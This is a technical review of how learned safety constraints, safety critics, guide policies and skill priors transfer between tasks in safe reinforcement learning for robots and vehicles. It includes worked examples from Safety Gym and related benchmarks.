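# Transfer of Learned Safety Constraints Across Tasks in Safe Reinforcement Learning

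## Constraints, costs and what can change between tasks

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error to earn reward while keeping harm below a limit. An agent that starts with no knowledge learns what is harmful partly by causing harm. This matters little in a simulator but is unacceptable on a road or in a hospital, so researchers try to reuse what an agent learned about harm in one task, the source task, when it starts another, the target task. The reused knowledge may be a trained estimate of risk, a cautious way of behaving, or a prohibition inferred from watching an expert. In the target task, it can rule out safe actions or allow harmful ones, depending on what it encodes and what has changed between the tasks.

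### Reward, cost and the limit

Many experiments in this field use Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a small robot has to reach a goal on a floor dotted with hazard zones. The state is the robot's position and speed, and the locations of the goal and hazards, at a given moment. The robot takes an action, such as turning or driving forward. The dynamics are the rule that determines how the action changes the state, either by fixing the next state or by giving the probabilities of several possible ones. The robot then receives a reward, a number that is higher when it has moved towards the goal. The policy is the rule the agent (here, the robot) uses to pick actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over an episode (one run of the task).

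Safety Gym also returns a second number, the cost, which is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A decision problem with a reward to maximise and a cost whose expected total must stay under a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman and write the problem as a search for the policy π that solves

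maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward and c the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ, usually just under 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over many episodes.

Because the limit applies to the average, individual episodes can exceed it. Suppose the limit is 10, a short route through a hazard has a cost of 20, and a detour has a cost of zero. A policy that picks each route at random half the time meets the limit exactly, although half its trips have double the permitted cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this form with six others, some of them much stricter. One caps the probability of ever entering a forbidden state, and another requires the cost to stay under its threshold at every step. Limiting the expected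 number of entries into a forbidden state also limits the probability of any entry, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. An agent that averages 0.01 entries per episode therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of any entry in a given episode. The expected-total form remains popular because its cost term has the same mathematical form as the reward term, so standard algorithms can handle both. The survey also cites its use with language models in Safe RLHF, a training method that balances the helpfulness of a model's answers against their harmfulness.

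### The multiplier as a price

A designer could skip the constraint and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. The Lagrangian method makes the penalty adjustable. It gives the agent the modified reward r − λc, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative, and it looks for the policy and the multiplier that solve

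max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

with J_r and J_c standing for the expected total reward and cost. Training alternates between two steps. The policy improves on the modified reward, and then the multiplier moves in proportion to the overspend: λ ← λ + α(J_c − d), with α a small step size. With a limit of 10, a measured cost of 25 and α = 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. If the cost later drops to 4, λ falls by 0.06. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint.

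*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that with unlimited data the procedure converges to the best policy that respects the limit, because in a CMDP the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value. In practice, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier tends to oscillate and overshoot, so the agent repeatedly breaks the limit during training. The ordinary update only accumulates the past amounts by which cost exceeded the limit. They damped the swings by adding one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. These terms need tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering the weight on the rate-of-change term from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from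 about 51 per cent to 99.8 per cent in a task where a car pushes a box.

The multiplier transfers poorly because it weights cost in the units of one particular reward. If the target task gives ten times as much reward for the same progress, the old multiplier penalizes cost only a tenth as heavily relative to that reward. The cost function c does not depend on the reward.

### Harm that has happened and harm that can no longer be avoided

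A car that can brake but not steer is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, so the car needs 100/10 = 10 m. At 9 m from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s even under full braking. If it were any closer at the same initial speed, it would hit the wall faster.

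The failure set contains the states in which harm has already happened, which here are those where the car is touching the wall. The unsafe set contains all states from which harm can no longer be avoided under the given dynamics. Here it consists of the failure set and every state in which the car's distance from the wall is less than v²/2a. The edge of the unsafe set is 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s and 40 m away at 20 m/s. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition. A state is safe if some policy can keep the system out of the failure set for all future time, even against the worst disturbance, such as wind or a patch of low friction. All other states form the unsafe set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube.

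A designer can specify the failure set without knowing how the car brakes. The failure set and the dynamics then determine the unsafe set, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows formally. If the car is given weaker brakes, the unsafe set grows, even though the wall has not moved and the failure set is the same.

Dynamics also affect how heavily a designer has to punish failure. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that once harm has become inevitable it arrives within some number of steps H. For the car that takes at most two seconds, the time it needs to stop. They then prove that the best policy always avoids the unsafe set if the agent receives a penalty C at every step after a failure, with

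C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough when harm follows within 10 steps. When it can take 100 steps, the formula asks for 1.74. A penalty chosen for a vehicle that stops quickly may therefore be too weak for a heavy one, even if both face the same wall. The proof assumes dynamics without randomness. For noisy systems Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, ask only that some policy avoid failure with high probability over a finite stretch of time.

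Safety terms in this literature are easy to misread because papers use them differently. Thomas and colleagues call the car at nine metres "irrecoverable". Eisele and colleagues call it "unviable" but still count it among the "safe states", because it has not failed yet. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, use "unsafe" for states that incur a cost, which is closer to the failure set.

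### What can differ between source and target

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) sorts transfer methods partly by how much they allow two tasks to differ. For the braking car, the main kinds of change between tasks have quite different consequences.

| What changes | Example | Failure set | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A new destination on the same road | Same | Same |
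| Dynamics | Rain makes the road slippery | Same | Larger |
| Position of hazards | The wall stands elsewhere | Moves | Moves with it |
| The constraint itself | Touching the kerb now counts as harm | Larger | Larger |
| Observations | A camera replaces the distance sensor | Same, seen through other inputs | Same, seen through other inputs |
| Actions | The car can now steer as well as brake | Same | Smaller |

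An action can keep the same label between tasks but have a different effect, which can make transfer unsafe. Taylor and Stone's running example is an underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley. If the target task turns the car round, the action labelled "forward" pushes it the other way. A safety check that uses the risk estimate learned for that label would then allow the wrong action.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions under which any policy that is safe in the source task is guaranteed to be safe in the target task, however different the rewards. Both tasks must offer the same actions. The source's cost limit must be at least as strict as the target's. Finally, any two target states that look identical in terms of the source task must have the same expected future cost, whatever the agent does. This third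 condition is the most restrictive and rules out most of the changes listed in the table. Yang and colleagues warn that if the cost function or the situations the agent meets change, the source task may provide no useful information about safety.

Mani and colleagues tested a milder change. Their agent learned to predict the number of steps from a state to the next cost in a Safety Gym button-pressing task. They then froze this predictor and used it in a goal-reaching task, extending the observations so that both tasks had the same number of inputs. The new agent learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than one without a predictor. But by the end of training it did worse than an agent that had learned its predictor from scratch in the goal task. Mani and colleagues attributed this to the different distribution of costly states in the two tasks. Training the transferred predictor further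 in the goal task closed the gap.

### What can be carried over

A constraint function marks states or actions as forbidden. If it describes only the failure set, it should still apply when the reward or dynamics change. For this reason, Ray and colleagues conjectured that prohibitions transfer better than goals. In their example, a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They gave no experimental evidence for this, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement listed safe transfer as an open problem.

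A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the discounted chance of future failure after an action in a state. It is more useful from moment to moment than a list of forbidden states because it gives warning before the agent is close to failure. However, it depends on the source dynamics, and usually also on how the policy that produced its training data behaved. A policy depends on even more of the source task, including the reward, unless its designers train it without one. Skill priors, models learned from past data that make useful sequences of actions likely in new tasks, similarly depend on the behaviour in that data. The least committal option is an initialisation, a set of starting parameters from which the agent adapts to the target task with little data. It doesn't fix what the agent treats as dangerous, but the agent has to collect that data in the target task, where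 its mistakes have consequences. Taylor and Stone expected low-level knowledge, tied to particular states and actions, to transfer between closely related tasks, and general concepts to transfer between less similar ones.

### How researchers score a transfer

The older measures of transfer do not account for harm. Taylor and Stone list five: performance at the start of the target task, performance at the end, total reward along the way, the ratio of that total with and without transfer, and the time needed to reach a set level. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticised earlier work on reusing policies for pursuing speed without considering the harm from bad exploratory actions. Yang and colleagues added safety versions of the old measures. The safety jump-start measures how much closer to the cost limit an agent begins with source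 knowledge than without it. Another measures how many interactions with the environment the source knowledge saves before the agent becomes safe.

Most evaluations use three main quantities: violations while learning the target task, violations by the final policy, and reward. A violation is an entry into a state, or a use of an action, that the true constraint forbids. Reward alone favours an agent that drives through hazards, while violation counts alone favour one that never moves. Mani and colleagues saw something close to the second outcome when they trained an agent to cross a small grid-world island without stepping into the water. After early penalties, it settled into moving back and forth between two or three dry cells near its starting point, far from the goal.

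Testing a finished policy doesn't reveal how often the agent violated its constraints during training. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, Mani and colleagues counted about 6,700 drops during training with a standard constrained algorithm, and about 4,800 when the agent also received their distance-to-danger estimate. Ray and colleagues therefore also report the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 10 per episode, a cost rate above 0.01 means that the average cost per training episode exceeded the limit. They acknowledge that a long run can average out high costs early in training, and that widely varying costs can produce the same rate as steady ones.

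One rule for ranking agents places every agent that meets the cost limit above every agent that does not, and then compares reward and cost rate. Under this rule, an agent that stands still and incurs no cost ranks above a productive agent whose average cost is 11 against a limit of 10. No agent that incurs any cost can beat the still agent on both reward and cost rate, and only its low reward shows that it is not doing the task.

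When a cautious teacher intervenes during training, Yang and colleagues score the behaviour that actually occurs, including the teacher's, separately from the learner's own policy. In their tests, EGPO, a method that relies on an expert's interventions, stayed within the limit throughout training, but its learned policy was unsafe without the expert. They exclude the teacher's own training from the score, on the grounds that it takes place in a controlled setting where unsafe behaviour does no damage. If the source task runs on a physical robot, however, its violations should be counted in the total.

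## Safety critics trained on earlier tasks

A safety critic learns from past failures to score new actions by their risk of causing another failure. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these scores stay useful when the task changes. Its method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), lets an agent fail in a source task where failures are tolerable, then uses the trained critic to restrict what the agent can try in a harder target task.

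### From failure labels to a risk score

SQRL needs only a label I(s), not a description of dangerous situations. The label is 1 if the agent has failed in state s (for example, the robot has fallen over or the hand has dropped its cube) and 0 otherwise. The source and target tasks share this label and have the same states and actions, but their rewards, dynamics and starting positions may differ. A failure ends the episode in both tasks.

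The label is still 0 one step before a fall, so it gives no warning. The critic supplies one by scoring every action a in every state s with a Bellman equation, which defines a score now in terms of the score one step later:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a safety discount, separate from the one applied to reward. If the agent has already failed, the score is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the average score at the next step. Training moves the critic's scores towards the right-hand side of the equation, one recorded step at a time. A fall first raises the score of the action just before it, then the score of the action before that, with the effect multiplied by γ at each step back.

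Suppose γ is 0.7 and the agent rejects any action that scores above 0.2. An action that makes failure certain in four steps scores 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the agent rejects it. If the certain failure is five steps away, the action scores 0.7⁵ = 0.17 and the agent takes it. The warning then comes one step later, which is too late if every action still available leads to the same failure. The score also mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. A 30 per cent chance of failing at the next step scores 0.21, nearly the same as certain failure four steps away.

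If the discount is too low, the critic can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. At 10 m/s and 9 m from the wall, the braking car will hit it after about 1.4 seconds even under full braking. If the controller chooses ten actions a second, the crash is 14 steps away, and a critic with a discount of 0.7 gives the state a value of 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.007. This is well below 0.1, the default threshold in SQRL, so the critic doesn't flag the state even though the car is already in the unsafe set. The discount would have to be about 0.85 or higher to flag it at that threshold. A discount that suits a light robot may therefore be too low to give a useful warning on a heavy one.

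Srinivasan and colleagues varied the threshold in a two-dimensional navigation task. A narrow bridge led to the goal between two pits of lava, and random noise in the agent's movements could push it over the edge. With a threshold of 0.2 the agent crossed the bridge, and with 0.05 it took the long way round. At the discount of 0.65 used in this task, the looser threshold blocks actions that are certain to lead to failure up to three steps ahead, and the stricter one up to six. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold and discount in the source task, because trying values in the target task would cause failures. Both values then transfer with the critic, even if failure takes longer to develop in the target task.

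### Masking, and which policy the critic should describe

To apply the threshold ε, SQRL removes the risky actions from the policy π and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

A robot's actions are usually continuous, so the program cannot check them all. It draws a batch of candidates, discards those with risk scores above the threshold, and picks among the rest in proportion to their original probabilities. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

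An action's score depends on what the policy does afterwards, so it matters which policy produced the critic's training data. Early in training the policy is almost random, so a safe step may come just before a dangerous one, and the resulting fall raises the score of both. A critic trained on all of this experience would overestimate the risk for a later agent whose dangerous actions the mask removes. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore gathered the critic's data with the mask switched on and kept only recent episodes. They also favoured actions that scored just below the threshold, because these show most clearly where the critic separates safe actions from dangerous ones.

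Their code differs from this design only in drawing the next action a′ from the unmasked policy when it computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It does so because the critic was so pessimistic at the start of training that the mask rejected most safe actions as well. The implemented score therefore combines the states that a masked agent visits with the actions that an unmasked agent might take next.

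In the target task, the agent starts from the pretrained policy and explores with the mask on. Its training objective includes an added term ν(ε − Q(s, a)), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier like the λ of a CMDP. This term trains the policy to propose acceptable actions, so that it relies less on the mask. Fine-tuning updates the policy and its multipliers but not the critic, so new experience in the target task does not correct any errors the critic makes there.

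### What the safety theorem requires

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning has an expected discounted failure below ε. The argument is short. A policy could exceed ε only by taking an action that scores above ε, and the mask has removed all such actions. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they made for the analysis and not for the experiments:

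- The critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead straight into failure does so with a probability above ε.
- The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
- In every state that is not itself a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another state that is not a failure.

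The assumption about direct failures excludes small risks, and without it the guarantee is weak. For example, a policy with a 4 per cent chance of failing at every step scores about 0.085 with a discount of 0.7, which is under the default threshold of 0.1. But it has about a 71 per cent chance of failing over the 30 steps of a navigation episode.

The assumption that a safe action always exists fails for the braking car, which has none in the instant before it hits the wall. If the dynamics are deterministic, the assumption implies that an agent that has not yet failed can always avoid failing. The unsafe set is then no larger than the failure set, so it leaves out states in which the car has not yet hit the wall but is too close to stop.

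Coverage is the assumption that matters most for transfer, and it is hard to satisfy because a new task almost always involves states and actions that are rare in the source data. For example, a robot that has practised walking slowly has little data on the leg movements of a faster gait. Even complete coverage would not be enough if the dynamics changed, because the critic averages over the next states that followed in the source task. The proof does not distinguish between the source and target dynamics.

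Gaps in coverage can arise even within one task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot handling a bag, with a critic that learns from the actions of a policy trained only to avoid failure. If that policy never grasps the bag, the critic has almost no data on dragging the bag across the table, which is the kind of action it will have to score once the robot starts work. *AnySafe* (2025) reports a related failure when the constraint moves. In its experiment, objects were moved through three regions, each protected by a fixed safety filter trained for that region, and through a new forbidden region between two of them. None of the three filters flagged the new region, but a filter that received an image of the new constraint at run time did.

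### How far the SQRL tasks were apart

In the navigation task, the SQRL agent fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. With the critic, it fell about 5 per cent of the time during fine-tuning, about a third as often as a robot with the same kind of pretraining but no critic. Learning was also steadier with the critic, because falls end episodes early and cut off the reward.

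The results were more mixed for a simulated five-fingered hand. It first learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees, and the target task required 135. With SQRL, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any of the comparison methods, four of which were earlier approaches to safe learning. But the policy without a critic was better at rotating the cube, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe their policy as potentially overcautious. A larger turn plausibly requires grips that looked dangerous during the smaller one.

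Filtering actions need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. That result relies on a filter that guarantees the agent never leaves the safe set. A learned critic does not guarantee this, and it can also wrongly reject a safe grip that the task may need.

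All these target tasks were close to their source tasks. The speed rose by a third and the rotation by half. In another test with the four-legged robot, the friction under its feet rose by 25 per cent. The body, sensors and definition of failure stayed the same. The experiments support reusing a critic when a familiar task becomes somewhat harder, but they don't show that a critic trained on walking would help a robot on stairs or near a new kind of hazard.

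### Handing control to a recovery policy

Rejecting an action is useful only if the policy can propose a better one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) instead uses two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. When its proposed action scores above the threshold, a recovery policy trained only to lower the critic's score takes over. The task policy then learns as if its own proposal had produced the outcome, so it can learn which proposals trigger a takeover. Without this relabelling, it rarely completed the task.

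Thananjeyan and colleagues gave Recovery RL and SQRL the same pretrained critic, which makes the comparison between them unusually well controlled. They scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations. Across six simulated domains, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On a physical surgical robot steering around obstacles, it scored about three times higher, but they compared it only with an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian one. They attribute the gain to separating the goals of completing the task and avoiding violations, which conflict when a single policy pursues both.

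They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In a task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, the recovery policy was in control for at least 95 per cent of the violations. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or when the recovery policy could not prevent the harm, so a better recovery policy would help in this task. On the physical surgical robot, the recovery policy was in control for none of the violations, which means the critic had failed to detect the danger and needed to be improved.

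The critic's training data could in principle come from other tasks in the same environment, but in their experiments Thananjeyan and colleagues used simple controllers to produce violations in the target environment, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the block-lifting task, this gave 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained a violation, and performance remained good with as few as 1,000 steps. Skipping the pretraining hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards. These results show how much it helps to train on failures in advance, but they do not test transfer between tasks.

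The best settings also varied widely. In one maze, the chosen discount factor and threshold block inevitable failure only two steps ahead. With a moving obstacle, the settings for one version of the method block it up to eight steps ahead. Raising the discount factor gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that high values spread the estimated risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

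### Deliberate pessimism

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately made their critic pessimistic, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues tried to keep theirs from being too pessimistic. Their training rule raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions already in the data. The critic therefore rates actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried as riskier than the data alone would suggest. The agent redraws its action up to 100 times until it finds one with acceptable risk. If it finds none, it takes the least risky.

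The threshold is ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the permitted failure probability and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. As V approaches χ, the threshold shrinks towards zero. If V exceeds χ, the threshold turns negative, and the agent has to take the least risky action it can find at every step.

In simulated navigation, pushing and walking, this method cut failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier approaches, with similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the limit to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early on. They also prove an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update:

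χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

ζ is a sampling error, Δ the critic's average overestimate, δ the largest allowed change to the policy, and ε_C the largest average change in failure risk that one step under the new policy can cause in any state. More pessimism lowers the limit. The last term can be enormous, however. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it multiplies ε_C by about 1,400, and a limit above 1 says nothing about a probability.

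In these experiments, agents learned single tasks from scratch. In a new task, pessimism about untried actions should reduce missed dangers but cause more false alarms. It would not catch every danger, because the training rule inflates scores only in states already in the data. When Mani and colleagues ran the method on two Safety Gym tasks, it kept safety costs lower than a rival algorithm did but earned less reward.

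Mani and colleagues also found that their steps-to-cost predictor worked better when trained on data from many past policies than on data from the current one alone, although such old data would make SQRL's critic too pessimistic. This difference may come from how the two methods use their estimates. SQRL forbids actions whose scores are too high, so an inflated score removes options. The predictor only adds information to the agent's observations, and the policy can learn how much weight to give it. However, like a heavily discounted critic, the predictor underestimates the risk at the start of a long one-way track that ends in danger.

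### An instinct network moved between tasks

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, carried a safety component into tasks with a different goal. Their "instinct" network is a second policy, with no risk score or threshold. It receives the state and the main policy's proposed action, and it outputs an action of its own together with a number m between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out a blend of the two:

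final action = m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action)

If the policy's action is to move forward at 0.1, the instinct's is to move back at 0.1, and m is 0.2, the agent moves back at 0.06.

Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals in a version of Safety Gym without hazards. They then froze it, added 24 hazard zones and trained the instinct to intervene. The instinct's reward was proportional to m and to progress towards the goal, so the instinct lost reward when it interfered needlessly. Progress made inside a hazard carried a heavy penalty. Because its reward also depended on the goal of the source task, the instinct did not learn about hazards alone.

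They then froze the instinct and paired it with an untrained policy in two new tasks. In Buttons, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In Push, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. Across ten training runs on Buttons, the agent with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions per run of about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes. Agents without an instinct collided substantially more often in both tasks, even when they started from a policy pretrained among hazards in the Goal task. The agent with the instinct earned a slightly lower reward on Buttons, where it moved more carefully and hazards sometimes blocked its path. On Push, the median reward was similar with and without the instinct.

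Both the goal and the layout of the hazards changed here, which is a bigger step than making a robot walk faster. Grbic and Risi gave buttons and goals separate sensors so that the skill of heading for a goal would not carry over automatically. But the hazards looked the same to the agent in all three tasks, which they had assumed would be the case, and the robot and its dynamics did not change. The experiment shows that the instinct could recognise familiar hazards in new places. An earlier version of the method used meta-learning, which turned out to be unnecessary for this kind of transfer.

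### Critics that predict, and critics shared between robots

A conventional safety critic outputs a single number that reflects both the dynamics and the policy's future behaviour. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a world model, a network that predicts the next state and whether it violates the constraint. To score an action, the system uses the model to simulate the current task policy a few steps ahead and adds up the predicted violations, discounting later ones. The model stays frozen while the robot learns, but the scores still change with the policy. This removes one source of error in a transferred critic, its dependence on the old policy, provided that the dynamics stay the same and the model has seen similar states.

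In four simulated tasks, the method reduced episodes with a failure by 43.6 per cent on average compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. Replacing the world model with the simpler critic from Recovery RL led to more failures in every task, from 14 per cent more when pushing an object past a vase to 92 per cent more when kicking a ball. On a physical robot arm, failures fell by 73.1 per cent over training runs of 50 episodes. Li and colleagues had pretrained the model on failures from the same task, chosen to resemble those the robot was likely to cause. They leave pretraining across different tasks and robots to future work.

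Other recent work trains a single critic for many situations from the start. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained one on five manipulation tasks and four simulated two-armed robots, then used it on a fifth robot without further training. They replaced the discounted failure probability with a safety margin:

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

h(s) is negative when the robot has failed, and s′ is the state that follows action a. V is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe from now on. It is negative throughout the unsafe set, however many steps away the failure is, and it does not depend on the task policy. It does depend on the robot's body, since the same movement of the hand can swing a longer elbow into an obstacle. Tabbara and colleagues therefore gave the critic the position and speed of every link in the arms. The shared critic and its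 safe policy reduced collisions on the unseen robot, and training on four robots generalised better than training on one. The tasks themselves were not new.

Sharing a critic between constraints has had mixed results. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares a general filter, which takes its constraint as a written instruction, with specialised filters for each constraint. In a grasping task, the general filter had a collision rate of 46 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the specialised filter, and intervened half as often. In a wiping task, the general filter's collision rate was 48 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the specialised filter. The general filter did best in a block-stacking task where the constraints differed only in which block they named.

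Further training can correct a transferred critic's errors, as it did for the predictor of Mani and colleagues. However, in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), it removed the benefit of pretraining an ordinary task critic, which estimates reward. The critic was pretrained on 64 tasks and gave robots an early advantage with unfamiliar scenes and objects. After one round of further training the advantage was gone, and the critic then fell behind one trained from scratch, possibly because long training had left the network less able to learn. A safety critic that keeps learning can also lose what it learned about danger as the agent becomes more careful and produces fewer failures to learn from. *FAITH* (2026) counters this by keeping old unsafe and near-miss experiences in the training data.

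*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that the value of safety transfer depended strongly on the environment and the algorithm. Transfer helped in the Walker Pathway task but not in the Humanoid Height task. Agents trained directly on Walker Pathway were so cautious that they left much of their permitted cost unused, while agents with transferred safety training used more of it.

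## Guide policies and skill priors learned in controlled settings

Researchers can transfer behaviour instead of an estimate of risk. A guide policy steers or replaces a new learner's actions, and a skill prior makes useful sequences of actions likely from the start. Both are learned in a simulator, in a laboratory or from recorded data, so training them does no harm in the target task.

### Training a guide without a goal

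Yang and colleagues designed guided safe exploration, or SaGui, for robots whose eventual task is unknown while they are in the laboratory. The source task had costs but no task reward. With only a cost limit, the guide policy could stand still, so they rewarded it for the distance it moved at each step and for randomness in its choice of actions. A guide trained with the randomness bonus alone was also safe, but it explored a smaller area, and students that learned from it needed more interactions to do well.

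In their Safety Gym tests, the target robot's sensors report the positions of the hazards and the goal, while the guide's observations leave out the goal. To use the guide in the target task, the program removes the goal readings and gives the guide the rest. This meets the conditions for safe transfer given earlier, because the goal's position doesn't affect what happens when the robot meets a hazard. The guide's expected cost is therefore the same in both tasks. This cost might differ if reaching the goal changed how the robot moved, for example by loading it with cargo.

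### Handing control to the student

The guide cannot complete the target task because it cannot see the goal. A second policy, the student, therefore learns the task with full observations. Its reward includes a term for imitating the guide:

r + β log π_guide(a | s)

β is the Lagrange multiplier on the student's own cost constraint, so the pull towards the guide weakens as the student becomes safer. Suppose the guide is ten times as likely to take action A as action B. The imitation term then favours A by 4.6 when β is 2, but by only 0.23 when β is 0.1. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed weight and one that shrank on a schedule. Both were about as safe in the simplest test, but the student learned more slowly.

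Imitation takes time to work, so the guide also controls the robot directly, under one of two rules. Linear decay chooses between the guide and the student at random and steadily lowers the guide's share. With control-switch, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over after the first cost until the episode ends. Under this second rule, the guide stops acting once the student can finish episodes without incurring a cost, rather than at a fixed time.

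Control-switch cannot prevent the first violation in an episode. That is acceptable in these experiments, where the limits were 5, 8 and 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Control-switch would not protect a robot whose first collision could destroy it.

### Violations and learning speed with a guide

The three target tasks ranged from a fixed map with one hazard to a map with eight hazards, a vase and a goal that all moved between episodes. Over ten runs per task, SaGui with control-switch kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. Its student also became safe and effective without the guide in all three tasks, which no other method achieved. SaGui soon earned rewards similar to those of EGPO, an expert-intervention method whose expert had already learned the target task.

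Two standard constrained algorithms without a guide broke the limit early in training and never became safe in the hardest task. Linear decay was unsafe in the two harder tasks. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues let only the guide collect data. Training was safe, but the student did not learn a good safe policy. When only the student collected data, it broke the limit early but ended up safe.

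They also pretrained the standard algorithms with the guide's movement reward and then continued training in the target task. This clearly helped only one algorithm, on the fixed map, and sometimes made results worse. How the guide is used therefore seems to matter as much as what it has learned. Mani and colleagues had more success transferring a policy together with their steps-to-cost predictor. Fine-tuning the predictor in the target task sped up learning and improved compliance with the limit. Their source policy had already learned a related task with a real reward, which may explain the difference.

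A later version brings the teacher in earlier. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a teacher on a simulated highway, again with a reward for movement, to help a student learn to change lanes. Their cost rises as the gap to another vehicle shrinks:

cost = max(0, 1 − gap/(T × speed))

T is the desired time gap. If T is two seconds and the car is travelling at 25 m/s, a gap of 40 m has a cost of 0.2 and a gap of 10 m has a cost of 0.8. The teacher takes over when the cost passes a threshold that adapts to how safely the student has been driving, so it can intervene before a crash. Compared with a standard Lagrangian method, the student crashed 75 per cent less often and drove 6.9 per cent faster.

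### Why safe examples are not enough

A skill prior can be built from recordings alone. PARROT, which Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, developed to speed up robot learning, uses a normalizing flow, an invertible function f that turns a vector of random noise z into an action suited to the current state. They trained it on up to 50,000 short recordings in which a robot arm successfully picked up or moved an object. In a new task, the policy chooses z and the flow converts it into an action. Even a random z then tends to produce a purposeful movement, such as reaching for an object. The probability of an action under the prior is

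p(a | s) = p_z(z) · |det ∂z/∂a|, with z = f⁻¹(a; s)

where p_z is a standard normal distribution and the second factor accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space of actions. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.

The robot used this prior to learn tasks involving unfamiliar objects, on which an ordinary algorithm made no progress. Singh and colleagues suggested that such priors might also help with safety, but did not test this. One way to do it would be to train the prior only on recordings that are both successful and safe.

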